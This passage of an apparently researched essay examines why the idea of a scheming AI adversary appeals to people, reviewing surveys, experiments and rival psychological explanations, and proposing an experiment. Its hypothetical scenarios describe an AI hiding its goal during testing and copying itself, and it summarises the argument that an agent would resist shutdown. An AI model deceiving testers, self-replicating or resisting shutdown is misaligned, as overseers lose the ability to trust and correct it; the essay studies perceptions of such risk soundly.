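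Others have since complained that the field neglects slow or structural dangers. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms that weaken society until a shock brings it down, and argues that most discussion concerns the takeover. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern in their paper on gradual disempowerment.

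Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that most described AI in human terms, while few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. But their search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI" as well as "existential risk", which made papers on the adversary scenario more likely to turn up. They searched only databases of academic journals, in September 2024, so they could not have included Kulveit and colleagues' paper, which was published later, or Christiano's essay, which is a blog post. The review also doesn't show whether papers on existential risk outnumber papers on other AI risks, such as biased algorithms.

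A survey of expert opinion gives a different impression. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. The five below had the highest average severity ratings if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

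| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

A catastrophe here means, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Competition between AI developers or states, which is clearly a structural risk, is tied for first place, and concentration of power is close behind. These experts, at least, do not neglect structural dangers, though they are a broader group than people who work on catastrophic risk.

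AI misalignment, the category for systems that pursue unintended goals, is not in the table. The experts thought practical safety measures would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, which implies about 17 per cent without those measures, the same as for competitive dynamics. The "dangerous capabilities" category also includes deception and a system's ability to spread itself, whether the system or a malicious person is to blame. A scheming AI would fit both this category and misalignment, so the way Saeri and colleagues divided up the risks may have lowered its rank.

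The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 per cent and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 per cent. If they had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. Their opinions varied widely, and the adversary scenario did not stand out.

Specialists may still prioritise the scenario without thinking it the most likely. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who believed that figure would have reason to work on preventing extinction even if job losses were almost certain, because extinction would be so much worse. Among such people, priority is a poor sign of psychological appeal because it may just reflect the size of the stakes.

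### Does the scenario get more attention?

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça (2025) argue that superintelligence has an unfair advantage over other threats in attracting people's concern. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whom people treat as having superhuman powers. Agar and Vilaça argue that threats can have charisma too, much as animals can. People care much more about saving the Siberian tiger than the sandy blind mole-rat, for example. They compare superintelligence to the tiger and attribute its charisma largely to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

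Agar and Vilaça also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, worrying about Skynet leaves less worry for other things. They accept that some of the recent increase in concern is reasonable, because ChatGPT was new evidence about what AI can do. They suspect that the rest comes from causes unrelated to how likely the danger is, such as a good film.

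Agar and Vilaça use the mole-rat to stand for climate change, not another AI risk. The comparison also fits structural AI risk well, since a tax system that slowly stops depending on workers would be hard to make into a film. It fits everyday AI harm less well, because some of that harm has villains, such as a swindler who uses a cloned voice. Their claim is also a conjecture, and they do not measure attention.

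The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi partly test the idea of a finite pool of worry, which predicts that people who worry more about existential risk will worry less about immediate harms. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people also rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, and other ratings of immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly.

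That makes a strong version of the finite pool unlikely, but reading five headlines once is a mild intervention. Participants could also rate every risk highly, since a high rating for one didn't limit their ratings for the others. Legislators have limited time, though, and one who spends an afternoon in a hearing on superintelligence can't spend it in one on benefit fraud algorithms, even if she would rate both risks highly.

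PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, describes the opposite problem. According to its article *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, most people first respond to the idea of existential risk from AI with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and fear often comes only after long thought. PauseAI points out that a superintelligence triggers none of our instinctive fears, such as those of heights or of large animals with sharp teeth. It adds that people find it easier to believe the comforting explanations that the warnings are company hype or come from a cult.

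If PauseAI is right about that, some people do find comfort in believing in a hidden plot, but one in which AI companies made up the superintelligence. PauseAI has presumably had many of these conversations, but it gives no figures, and a campaign group has an interest in treating disagreement as denial. It also seems to have written the page not long after May 2023, and ridicule may be less common now that 73 per cent of Americans tell Quinnipiac they are concerned about human survival.

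Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view after testing messages on the public. They argue that campaigns based on extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as job loss, damaged relationships or poor mental health. Their reasons include that people avoid thinking about death and that they can't connect the extinction story to their own lives, as Theusch could connect job losses to his trucks.

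People can ridicule a scenario and still be fascinated by it, and they laugh at Skynet partly because they all remember it. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" that make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. The AI adversary scenario most plausibly appeals to people more than other AI risks in the sense that it is easier to remember and talk about, even if they don't find it likely or frightening.

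Many people claim that the AI adversary scenario gets too much attention, but most of these claims aren't based on measurements. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how discussion of existential risk from AI reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, and how the editors of *Nature* responded by urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. The editors were right that politicians were discussing it, but a few prominent speeches don't show how much time officials or readers gave to each kind of risk. To measure that, researchers would have to count the newspaper articles on each kind and how many people read past the headline.

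## Does a lack of control predict belief in an AI adversary?

No published study seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would lower people's sense of personal control, or at least measure it, and then ask how strongly they believe in an AI adversary compared with some other AI risk. Two searches for such a study in October 2026, one of the web and one of the preprint server arXiv, found none. Two more searches, of the web and the medical database PubMed, for research on AI and people's general sense of control found surveys but no direct test. These four searches could easily have missed a study, especially an unpublished one.

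Several studies come close to testing this, but most vary what participants read about a machine and don't manipulate how much control participants feel over their own lives.

### Feeling powerless because of AI

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, came nearest to testing this, with an online survey of 300 Americans. Participants rated ten statements about conspiracies. Half described conspiracies by people, such as governments and corporations using AI to monitor everyone. The other half described conspiracies by AI itself, such as collecting information to monitor and control humanity, which is close to the AI adversary scenario. The average rating was 3.17 out of 7, so participants leaned towards disbelief.

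People who felt they lacked control because of AI believed these statements more strongly (r = .54). This correlation is much higher than those between a low general sense of control and conspiracy belief, which were about .2 in Stojanov and colleagues' study and .04 to .06 in Biddlestone and colleagues' review. But the question about control was whether important areas of people's lives had become uncontrollable "because of AI". Anyone who said yes was already blaming AI for something, so the two measures partly overlap.

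The question about control may also have measured a general worry about AI. Answers to it correlated strongly with feeling personally threatened by AI (r = .68) and with thinking that AI threatens society (r = .55). The published correlations imply that, holding perceived threat to society constant, the correlation between lack of control and conspiracy belief falls from .54 to about .30. That is still substantial, but the average answer to the control question was only 1.99 out of 7, so few participants felt that AI had taken much control away from them.

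Zhao and colleagues also asked why people who thought AI could act independently believed more in AI conspiracies. Perceived threat to society accounted for part of the link. Lack of control accounted for less than a third as much, and that result was barely statistically significant.

This survey is only loosely relevant to the claim that low personal control is one reason people favour the AI adversary scenario. It did not ask about other AI risks, so people who felt powerless might have rated job losses or faulty software just as highly. We also cannot tell from it whether participants blamed the machine or the people behind it, because those who believed one kind of conspiracy tended to believe the other (r = .78) and the researchers combined the two into a single score.

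### Does an independent machine look like an enemy?

Zhao and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an imaginary AI system that recommends products in a shopping app. The system either needed instructions from users or worked without them, and it served either the users' interests or the app developers'. Participants who read about the independent version believed more strongly in conspiracies involving ShopWise than those who read about the version that needed instructions (3.74 out of 7, compared with 2.83), a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.35 standard deviations in an experiment with a banking chatbot, and about 0.43 in one where 797 people in the United States and China read about the shopping app. People were also more suspicious when the AI served the developers or the bank, by 0.3 to 0.5 standard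 deviations.

These results support the claim that people can see an AI system as an enemy. The more a system acts by itself and for someone else's benefit, the more people suspect a plot. But they may suspect one for reasons other than wanting an enemy. Zhao and colleagues' descriptions of the independent system suggested that it might invade people's privacy, which is a fair reason to trust it less. Even then, the average suspicion rating stayed below the middle of the scale.

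The effect of the system's interests also varied by country. In the last experiment, learning that the app served its developers raised conspiracy belief by about 0.8 standard deviations among Chinese participants but only about 0.2 among Americans. The small effect among Americans is odd, because an enemy's interests must conflict with its victims' and Americans believed more in the conspiracies overall.

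A second group, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), found much weaker effects of independence in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments, they described an imaginary assistant called Corion to 2,702 Americans. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on. In one example, it turned on when a breeze cooled the room, then abandoned its assigned calculations and spent a long time reading about wind. The other Corion stayed off until someone needed a calculation.

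In the first experiment, participants rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 for the other version. But Corion's autonomy had only a small effect on how harmful they thought AI was in general. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations among the 254 people in that experiment, about 0.24 among 741 people in the third and about 0.11 among 1,451 people in the fourth. It did not change support for banning advanced AI in any of the three.

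There is good reason not to expect much fear of Corion, because all participants also read that its boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues went home. In the first experiment, autonomy raised people's agreement that AI systems deserve respectful treatment by 0.44 standard deviations, more than it raised their perception of harm. So people can see a machine as an agent with its own goals and sympathise with it. The AI adversary scenario adds deception, which was absent from the description of Corion, and a conflict with human interests. These may matter more than autonomy.

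Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion could feel. This matters because Glick thought a convincing scapegoat needs malicious intent, and it is hard to imagine malice in something that feels nothing. In the second experiment, with 256 people, a Corion that could feel made AI seem 0.32 standard deviations more harmful. There was no such effect in the two larger experiments. Participants read that this Corion's moods ranged from mild irritation to intense excitement, but the only example was of it enjoying the breeze, so the experiments do not show how people would react to a resentful machine.

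### Locus of control and fear of AI

Other researchers have measured people's sense of control without varying the AI. They usually ask about locus of control, the degree to which someone thinks that what happens to them depends on what they do. A student with an internal locus of control thinks her exam marks depend on how much she studies, while one with an external locus thinks they depend on luck or the examiner's mood.

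The largest of these surveys, *From Locus of Control to Fear*, covered 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in four countries in July 2023. Internal locus of control had no direct association with fear of autonomous robots and AI, but it had two opposing indirect associations through difficulty tolerating uncertainty. People who felt in charge of their lives worried more about the future, which was associated with more fear of AI. But they were also less likely to freeze when uncertain, which was associated with less fear. An external locus of control was indirectly associated with more fear, through more freezing.

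Compensatory control theory predicts the result about external control but not the result about worry, because people with plenty of personal control should have less need to fear an enemy. The two paths might cancel each other out, which would explain why the survey found no direct link. The participants were mostly women, with an average age of 21, and the researchers recruited whoever would answer an online form. The result may not apply to older people, or to opinions formed since 2023.

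Two smaller surveys fit the hypothesis somewhat better. *Attitude towards AI* surveyed 281 people in Britain and 281 in the Arab world, and in both groups, those with a more internal locus of control were more accepting of AI. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* surveyed 543 people from several countries and found that those with a more internal locus of control were more likely to hold an overly optimistic view that neglects AI's dangers. However, that view overlapped strongly with liking AI, so the study may show only that confident people like new technology.

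None of these surveys tests the hypothesis, because a score for fear of AI does not separate fear of a machine uprising from fear of losing a job. They do suggest that people with little control are slightly more afraid of AI in general, mostly because they are more anxious. If anxiety is the cause, it would probably also raise belief in structural and everyday risks.

### Fear of machines can lower people's sense of control

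Surveys like these also can't show which came first. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments that Liying Xu and colleagues ran in China. They started from compensatory control theory but reversed the order of events, so that the threat from robots came before the loss of control. In the first, 270 people read a news article about robots replacing human labour or one that dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read about job losses felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred stricter social hierarchies.

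In the second experiment, 400 people read one of the same articles and then wrote about either an ordinary routine or a time when they had been in control. After the article about job losses, people who wrote about their routine wanted more hierarchy, but people who remembered being in control did not. This is better evidence that control matters than the first experiment, because an alarming article affects readers in many ways besides making them feel powerless.

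The last experiment resembles the one in which Sullivan and colleagues had students read a reassuring or an alarming essay about the government. Xu and colleagues showed 458 people a video of robots that either did complicated tasks well or struggled with them, then had them read that society either had strong laws for dealing with AI or was unprepared. The skilful robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read that society was unprepared. If the result holds up, it supports Sullivan's idea that people need other sources of order when they can't rely on their institutions. But Xu and colleagues asked about hierarchy, not enemies, so it is unclear whether the participants also became more suspicious of the robots.

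Learning about AI in government seems to have a similar effect. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 81.6 per cent of people who read about the risk of depending on AI felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 per cent of a group who read about human decision-making.

If a survey found that people who feel powerless tend to believe in a scheming AI, the belief might have caused the feeling. Someone who has just read that a superintelligence will probably kill everyone has reason to feel less in control. Both effects could also occur. News about automation could make a truck driver feel powerless, and that feeling could then make him more likely to believe that the machines are plotting. Researchers could test this by using Xu and colleagues' articles and adding questions about an AI adversary.

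### Control over the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, surveyed 1,409 Americans of different religions and none. Nearly a third believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers developed a five-part questionnaire that measures how close people think the end is, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much personal influence they think they have over it, and whether they think it will turn out to be good.

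Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk and rated how severe it was. One kind, technological risk, included unregulated AI. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs account for about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived severity.

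The questionnaire's measure of personal control covers influence over the end of the world, whereas the hypothesis concerns control over one's own life. Most people presumably feel in charge of their jobs, health and families while thinking they can do nothing about the apocalypse, so a low score would not show that someone lacks personal control.

The results for control are also more about what people would do about a risk than whether they believe in it. According to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*, people who felt some personal control over the apocalypse were more willing to accept drastic government action. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who think their actions matter, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. This fits the view that an enemy reassures people only if they can act against it. But the study was a survey,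 and naturally confident people may both feel influential and worry less.

People who thought that a divine force controls the end of the world were less willing to support measures to prevent it. They seem to see a powerful agent with a plan as a reason to leave matters alone. It is hard to tell from these data whether a machine with a plan would have the same effect, because the questionnaire offers only human and supernatural causes. An AI adversary fits neither well, since humans would build it but it would then act against them.

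The press release and news reports combine the five kinds of risk, so they do not show whether personal control relates differently to technological risk. With 1,409 people divided among the five kinds, about 280 would have rated technological risk, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about .17. Even so, the rating would cover disinformation as well as AI, and would not distinguish a scheming system from a badly regulated one.

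### The missing experiment

A direct experiment would have to lower people's sense of control without telling them anything about AI. Xu and colleagues' article on job losses would not work because it both threatens people's sense of control and gives them evidence about what machines can do.

Half of the participants could write about an unpleasant event they could not influence, such as losing a job when a factory closed. The other half could write about an equally unpleasant event they did influence, such as leaving a job after a quarrel. *Compensatory Control* attributes the effects it describes to a lack of personal control, not to threat or negativity in general. If that is right, the two groups should differ.

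Before the main study, the researchers would need to check that their task lowers people's sense of control, because the memory task in the large replication on belief in God did not. They should use separate participants for this check, in case answering questions about control restores that sense. The writing task in Stojanov and colleagues' first experiment did lower it, so it is a reasonable place to start. Readers who do not know the hypothesis could check that the two kinds of event are equally unpleasant.

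Every participant would next read three short scenarios in random order. In all of them, a national benefits office wrongly stops payments to 200,000 families for a year, for one of these reasons:

- **Adversary:** the AI system that runs the payments has a goal its developers never intended. It hides this during testing, then diverts the money to pay for computers on which it can copy itself.
- **Structural:** government agencies compete to show the largest savings. Each hands more decisions to AI systems than its staff can check, and errors pile up although every official has followed the rules.
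- **Everyday:** a badly tested program treats moving house as a sign of fraud.

Because the harm is the same in each scenario, its size can't explain a preference for the adversary. But a payments system that steals is a much smaller enemy than a superintelligence. Researchers could add a pair of scenarios in which people permanently lose control of their governments, once to a scheming AI system and once through the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. No everyday harm is large enough to compare with these.

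Participants would rate how likely each scenario is within ten years and how much it worries them, then choose the one they most want to read more about. The researchers should also ask about trust in government before the writing task, to test Sullivan's condition about unreliable institutions.

The last part would test whether the adversary makes people feel more in control. Each participant would read a longer article about one of the three scenarios, or about an unrelated subject, and then say how much control they felt over their lives. The unrelated article would provide the comparison that the Al-Qaeda experiment by Sullivan and colleagues lacked.

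### How many people it would need

For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent. If a control threat raises belief by 0.38 standard deviations, van Elk and Lodder's corrected average, each group needs about 109 people. If it raises belief by 0.20, each group needs about 392.

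Those numbers are enough to show that powerless people believe more in the adversary, but the hypothesis is that their belief in the adversary rises more than their belief in other risks. This is an interaction, which is harder to detect because it compares two differences, each of which varies by chance. If each person read only one scenario, every group would have to be twice as large. Having everyone rate all three avoids this, provided that a person's ratings of different scenarios are fairly similar (the table assumes a correlation of .5). The rise must be larger for the adversary than for each of the other two scenarios, so each comparison needs 90 per cent power to keep the chance of detecting both differences above 80 per cent.

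| What the experiment tests | Groups | People per group if d = 0.38 | People per group if d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control threat raises belief in the adversary | 2 | 109 | 392 |
| It raises that belief more than belief in one other scenario (each person reads one) | 4 | 217 | 784 |
| It raises that belief more than belief in both others (each person reads all three) | 2 | 146 | 525 |

The table assumes that the control threat does not change belief in the other scenarios. If the threat raised belief in those scenarios half as much as it raised belief in the AI adversary, the interaction would be half as large and the researchers would need four times as many people.

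A sensible sample would be 1,050 people, with 525 in each group. After the control threat, about 131 people would read each of the four articles, enough to detect a difference in felt control of 0.38 standard deviations but not one of 0.20. If the true effect on belief is as small as the association between low personal control and conspiracy belief in Biddlestone and colleagues' review (d of about 0.08), even the simplest comparison would need about 2,450 people per group. An effect that small would hardly explain why a scenario appeals to people.

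### What the results would mean

The hypothesis would be supported if the control threat increased belief in the adversary more than belief in either of the other two scenarios, and if people who then read about the adversary felt more in control than those who read the unrelated article. If only belief increased, the results would support enemy attribution but not the idea that the enemy is comforting, because they would suggest that feeling powerless makes people suspicious of machines without the suspicion helping them feel more in control.

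If belief in all three scenarios rose by the same amount, a loss of control would seem to make people gloomier about AI in general. If belief rose only in the everyday scenario, perhaps because faulty software has made people feel powerless before, the hypothesis would be wrong about which risk appeals to them. If participants preferred the adversary equally whether or not they had gone through the control threat, something other than the threat would have to explain the preference.

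The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be no difference between the groups even though the control threat clearly lowered people's sense of control. With 525 people in each group, an estimate of zero would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.12 standard deviations, which would rule out even the smaller effect in the table. If the threat failed to lower people's sense of control, the result would not be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

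Defenders of the theory could still answer that a few minutes of writing can't reproduce the effect of months of powerlessness. To test that, researchers could ask workers about the same three scenarios several times over a few years, and compare those whose employers closed with those who kept their jobs. The closures would need to be unrelated to AI, such as a factory closing after it lost its main customer, because workers replaced by software have learned something about AI as well as losing control. Asking the questions before anyone lost a job would also show whether the feeling of powerlessness came before the belief in a scheming machine.

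## What else could explain why an AI adversary is compelling?

A scheming AI could hold people's attention for reasons unrelated to how powerless they feel. People readily see minds in machines that misbehave, and they look for a culprit when someone suffers. Researchers have practical reasons to study single agents, and since 2025 AI systems have given people more reason to worry about them. Most of these explanations could be true at once, and one or two are hard to separate from compensatory control theory. But they make different predictions about who will find the scenario compelling, and when.

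### Machines with minds of their own

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey finding that most people scold their computer when it won't do what they want, and nearly three quarters swear at it. Waytz and colleagues argue that people treat objects as if they had minds partly because of effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. People know a lot about human minds, so imagining one inside a puzzling machine gives them a way to guess what it will do next.

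In one of their experiments, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. In one version, users could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the other, Clocky did one of the two, and users couldn't predict which. Participants attributed a mind, intentions and emotions more to the unpredictable gadgets than to the predictable ones, though both average ratings were low, at 2.02 and 1.69 out of 7. They also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient.

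Another experiment kept the machine the same and varied how much people wanted to predict it. Of 63 people who watched videos of a household robot, some received a dollar each time they correctly guessed its next move. They attributed more of a mind to the robot than people who just watched (2.20 compared with 1.65), although guessing may also have made them watch more closely. Finally, 42 people wrote about a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, treating two of them as humanlike and describing the other two objectively. They felt they understood and could predict the two they had treated as humanlike better, by about a third of a standard deviation.

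These results suggest an explanation for suspicion of AI that doesn't depend on people's circumstances. A chatbot may change its answer to the same question from one day to the next, or cite a book that doesn't exist, and this could lead even someone with a secure job and a happy family to wonder about its intentions. Compensatory control theory predicts that trouble elsewhere in life, such as an illness or a layoff, also makes people more likely to see a planner behind the AI's behavior.

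The two accounts overlap, however. Waytz and colleagues cite Kay's study of belief in God and Whitson and Galinsky's work on patterns, and suggest that these reactions may all serve one wish for competence. They also describe a study of two dogs, one predictable and one not, in which people with a strong desire for control saw the dogs as more humanlike than other people did. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (Waytz, 2011) again lists Kay's work among the evidence that wanting control makes people see minds. If that is right, anthropomorphism may be one effect of lacking control. An experiment could separate the accounts by varying both the machine's predictability and the participants' sense of control over their own lives.

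People can also see a mind in an AI without seeing an enemy. Participants who read about Corion, the assistant that could turn itself on, became more sympathetic to AI systems as well as slightly more worried about them. Whether people see an enemy may depend on whether they are angry. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley, one of Waytz's co-authors, gives the example of a driver who attributes a mind to a car and gets angry at it when it won't start, but does neither when it starts.

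### Frightened people and hidden agents

Fear may have the effect that the theory attributes to a loss of control. Mao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, ran five studies in China with a total of 1,171 people, using alarming information about the monkeypox virus, genetically modified food and Japan's release of nuclear wastewater as threats. People under threat believed more strongly in conspiracies by groups other than their own. The analysis suggested that agency detection and the tendency to see patterns that are not there each accounted for part of the effect, and both did so in the last two studies.

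Van Elk and Lodder, by contrast, found that control threats did not affect agency detection. Both results could be right if danger makes people look for agents but a lack of control does not. Zhao and colleagues' survey of AI conspiracy beliefs fits this reading, since seeing AI as a threat to society explained more of those beliefs than feeling a lack of control did.

But Mao and colleagues measured agency detection and did not increase it directly. Someone who already distrusts foreigners may both see more agents in ambiguous material and believe more readily that foreigners are plotting. The studies also concerned human groups. A frightened person who looks for an agent behind AI might settle on an American company or the Chinese government, because it is easier to imagine them plotting than a machine.

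An uncontrollable but pleasant event, such as an unexpected inheritance, would help test whether fear or a lack of control makes people look for hidden agents. If fear is the cause, the inheritance should not have this effect.

### Blame needs a culprit

Another explanation is based on how people make moral judgements. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand wrongdoing through a template in which someone intends harm and causes someone else to suffer. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had earlier argued that people who see only a victim or only a wrongdoer infer the other. For example, when a family drowns in a flood that nobody caused, some people will ask why God did it.

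The AI adversary scenario fits the template completely, because a system intends harm and people suffer it. Structural AI risk has victims but nobody who meant to hurt them, and the same is often true of everyday AI harm. This lack of intent seems to affect how angry people get. Hilliard and two co-authors, in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), cite evidence that people feel less moral outrage about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, because an algorithm can't discriminate on purpose. They add that people also seem reluctant to blame those who built it. In a story where the AI does intend harm, a lack of intent would no longer limit people's anger.

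This account predicts that people will look hardest for a culprit when there are many victims and no obvious human suspect, whether or not they feel in control of their own lives. It also predicts that a convincing human culprit will make the machine less interesting. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, people could blame officials and ministers, so they had no need to attribute a plan to the algorithm.

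Gray and Wegner's idea also partly overlaps with the control account. Waytz cites it alongside Kay's work as evidence that people see a mind in God when they want a predictable world. Finding a culprit often also explains what happened, so an experiment on blame would have to measure whether people felt more in control afterwards.

### Villains and faces

Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist, argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2006 that climate change alarms people too little because it lacks the features they evolved to notice in a threat. Status-Q's *If only gay sex caused global warming…* gives his main example. Anthrax kills almost nobody in a typical year and influenza kills a quarter to half a million people, but people worry more about anthrax because someone has to send it on purpose. According to Zuckerman's notes on a 2007 talk, *Poptech happiness and risk*, Gilbert made the point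 by saying that global warming has no face. He also speculated that if lightning had brought down the plane that destroyed the World Trade Center, nobody would remember the year.

The AI adversary scenario has features that Gilbert thought climate change lacked. A scheming system acts on purpose, offends people's sense of right and wrong by lying to them, and may strike suddenly. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe has none of these features, however bad the result.

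Gilbert's essay was an opinion piece, and readers soon raised objections. In *We are the villain* (2006), a selection of letters in the Los Angeles Times, one reader pointed out that Europeans have the same brains and face the same faceless threat, yet pay more for petrol and drive less. Another argued that climate change does have a villain, and that it is us. Rothschild and colleagues' experiments partly support the second reader, since students were quite willing to blame oil companies for climate change, which shows that people can find a villain for a threat that has no obvious one.

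Three days after the essay appeared, Emerson (2006), in *Brains tuned to respond to specific risk signals*, forwarded it from a mailing list about existential risks to another list. People who wrote about dangerous AI therefore had an early reason to think that warning about an agent works better than warning about a process, although forwarding the essay doesn't show that anyone followed its advice.

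Films may have done more than any essay to make an AI adversary compelling. Hilliard and co-authors open with *I, Robot*, a 2004 film about a robot rebellion, and argue that such stories, exaggerated news coverage and a lack of knowledge about AI feed the fear of a robot takeover. Two of the three work at Holistic AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, and the paper proposes education and better risk management as remedies. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Field's survey of AI experts complicates the claim about knowledge, because the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas. Hilliard and co-authors are writing about the general public, though, and a little knowledge could calm the public even if a lot of it alarms specialists.

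If stories are the cause, people who grew up with murderous robots on screen should find the scenario more compelling than people who grew up with helpful ones, regardless of how much control they feel they have. This would be hard to test with a survey, because fearful people may choose frightening films. The story explanation is also mainly about attention. It explains why someone remembers *Terminator* better than a report on benefit fraud software, but it doesn't predict that the person will feel calmer afterwards.

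### Dread and the unknown

Gilbert's theory gives agents a special role, but a longer tradition of research on risk perception, associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic, explains perceived risk without one. When people rate many hazards on many qualities, most of the differences between hazards fall along two dimensions. One is dread, which combines fear, deadliness and the potential for catastrophe. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which combines unfamiliarity and newness. Laypeople's judgements of risk mostly follow dread.

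Superintelligence should score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, since it could kill everyone and nobody has ever encountered one. Structural AI risk is just as unfamiliar, but like climate change, it may not inspire much dread. In one survey that compared natural hazards, people rated climate change and sea-level rise as among the most unknown, yet dreaded them less than fog and dust storms. Slow changes seem to inspire little dread even when their consequences are enormous.

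The dread and novelty account therefore predicts, unlike the control account, that a sudden catastrophe with no agent behind it will frighten people as much as an equally deadly and equally new takeover by a scheming machine. An example would be thousands of AI systems accidentally crashing the food supply in a single day. If people found that accident much less alarming than the takeover, dread and novelty could not be the whole explanation.

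In research on risk perception, people usually judge a hazard riskier when they can't control it and did not choose to face it. A superintelligence that nobody could stop should therefore be more frightening than one that governments could switch off. That result would give little support to the idea that an AI enemy is comforting, but it would not refute compensatory control theory, since someone could be frightened and still feel that the world made more sense.

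### An agent is easier to study than an economy

Specialists may have a reason of their own to favour the AI adversary. Economists and philosophers have a standard model of a rational agent, which chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks that outcome is if it takes action *a*, and U(o) is how much it wants the outcome. The expected value of the action is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all possible outcomes. Someone can use this formula to reason about a superintelligence without knowing what it wants. Almost any U gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would get less of whatever it values if it were off. Bostrom's argument about self-protection and resources has roughly this form.

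An economy has no single utility function. Each company's best choice depends on what the others do, and ten companies that each choose between two policies can end up in 1,024 combinations. To say anything about how people might lose influence, researchers also have to account for laws, voters, habits and prices. Experiments are harder too, because a small team can test in an afternoon whether a language model in a simulated office lies to its manager, but it can't run a similar test on the labour market.

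This could lead researchers to write more about scheming than they would if they chose topics by importance. Bareis and colleagues found that few papers on existential risk considered politics or infrastructure, which fits this explanation, although their search terms favoured papers about rogue AI. Saeri and colleagues' survey fits less well, because the experts rated competitive dynamics as severe as any risk on the list. Convenience may affect what people publish more than what they believe. The difficulty also depends partly on who enters the field, since economists already model economies.

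If people prefer a single AI adversary because it is easier to study than institutions, the preference should appear among those who build models or run experiments, and it should shrink as methods for studying institutions improve. Truck drivers and nurses don't have this reason, but they might still acquire the preference indirectly, because journalists report what researchers publish.

### Fearing agents is different from taking comfort in them

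All these explanations can account for why an agent grips people without assuming that anyone is glad to have an enemy. There is also some evidence that people would rather not have one. In one survey, 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, compared ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes, one natural and one caused by human activity, such as the same burns from a nearby lightning strike or a downed power line. They said which they would prefer if one had to happen to them. Across the ten pairs, 97 people showed a statistically significant preference for the natural version, and nobody showed one for the human-made version. In nine of the ten pairs, more people considered the human-made version more dangerous.

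This is close to the choice that participants in the enemy experiments never had, but the survey compared nature with human carelessness, such as a broken furnace or a fallen cable, rather than with an enemy. A second group of 91 people did attribute more responsibility to a perpetrator in nine of the ten human-made versions, and felt more outrage at seven of them. The researchers also didn't lower anyone's sense of control. If the popular version of the enemy theory is right, a control threat should weaken the preference for lightning over power lines, and should shift preferences from chance toward a deliberate attack even more than toward an accident.

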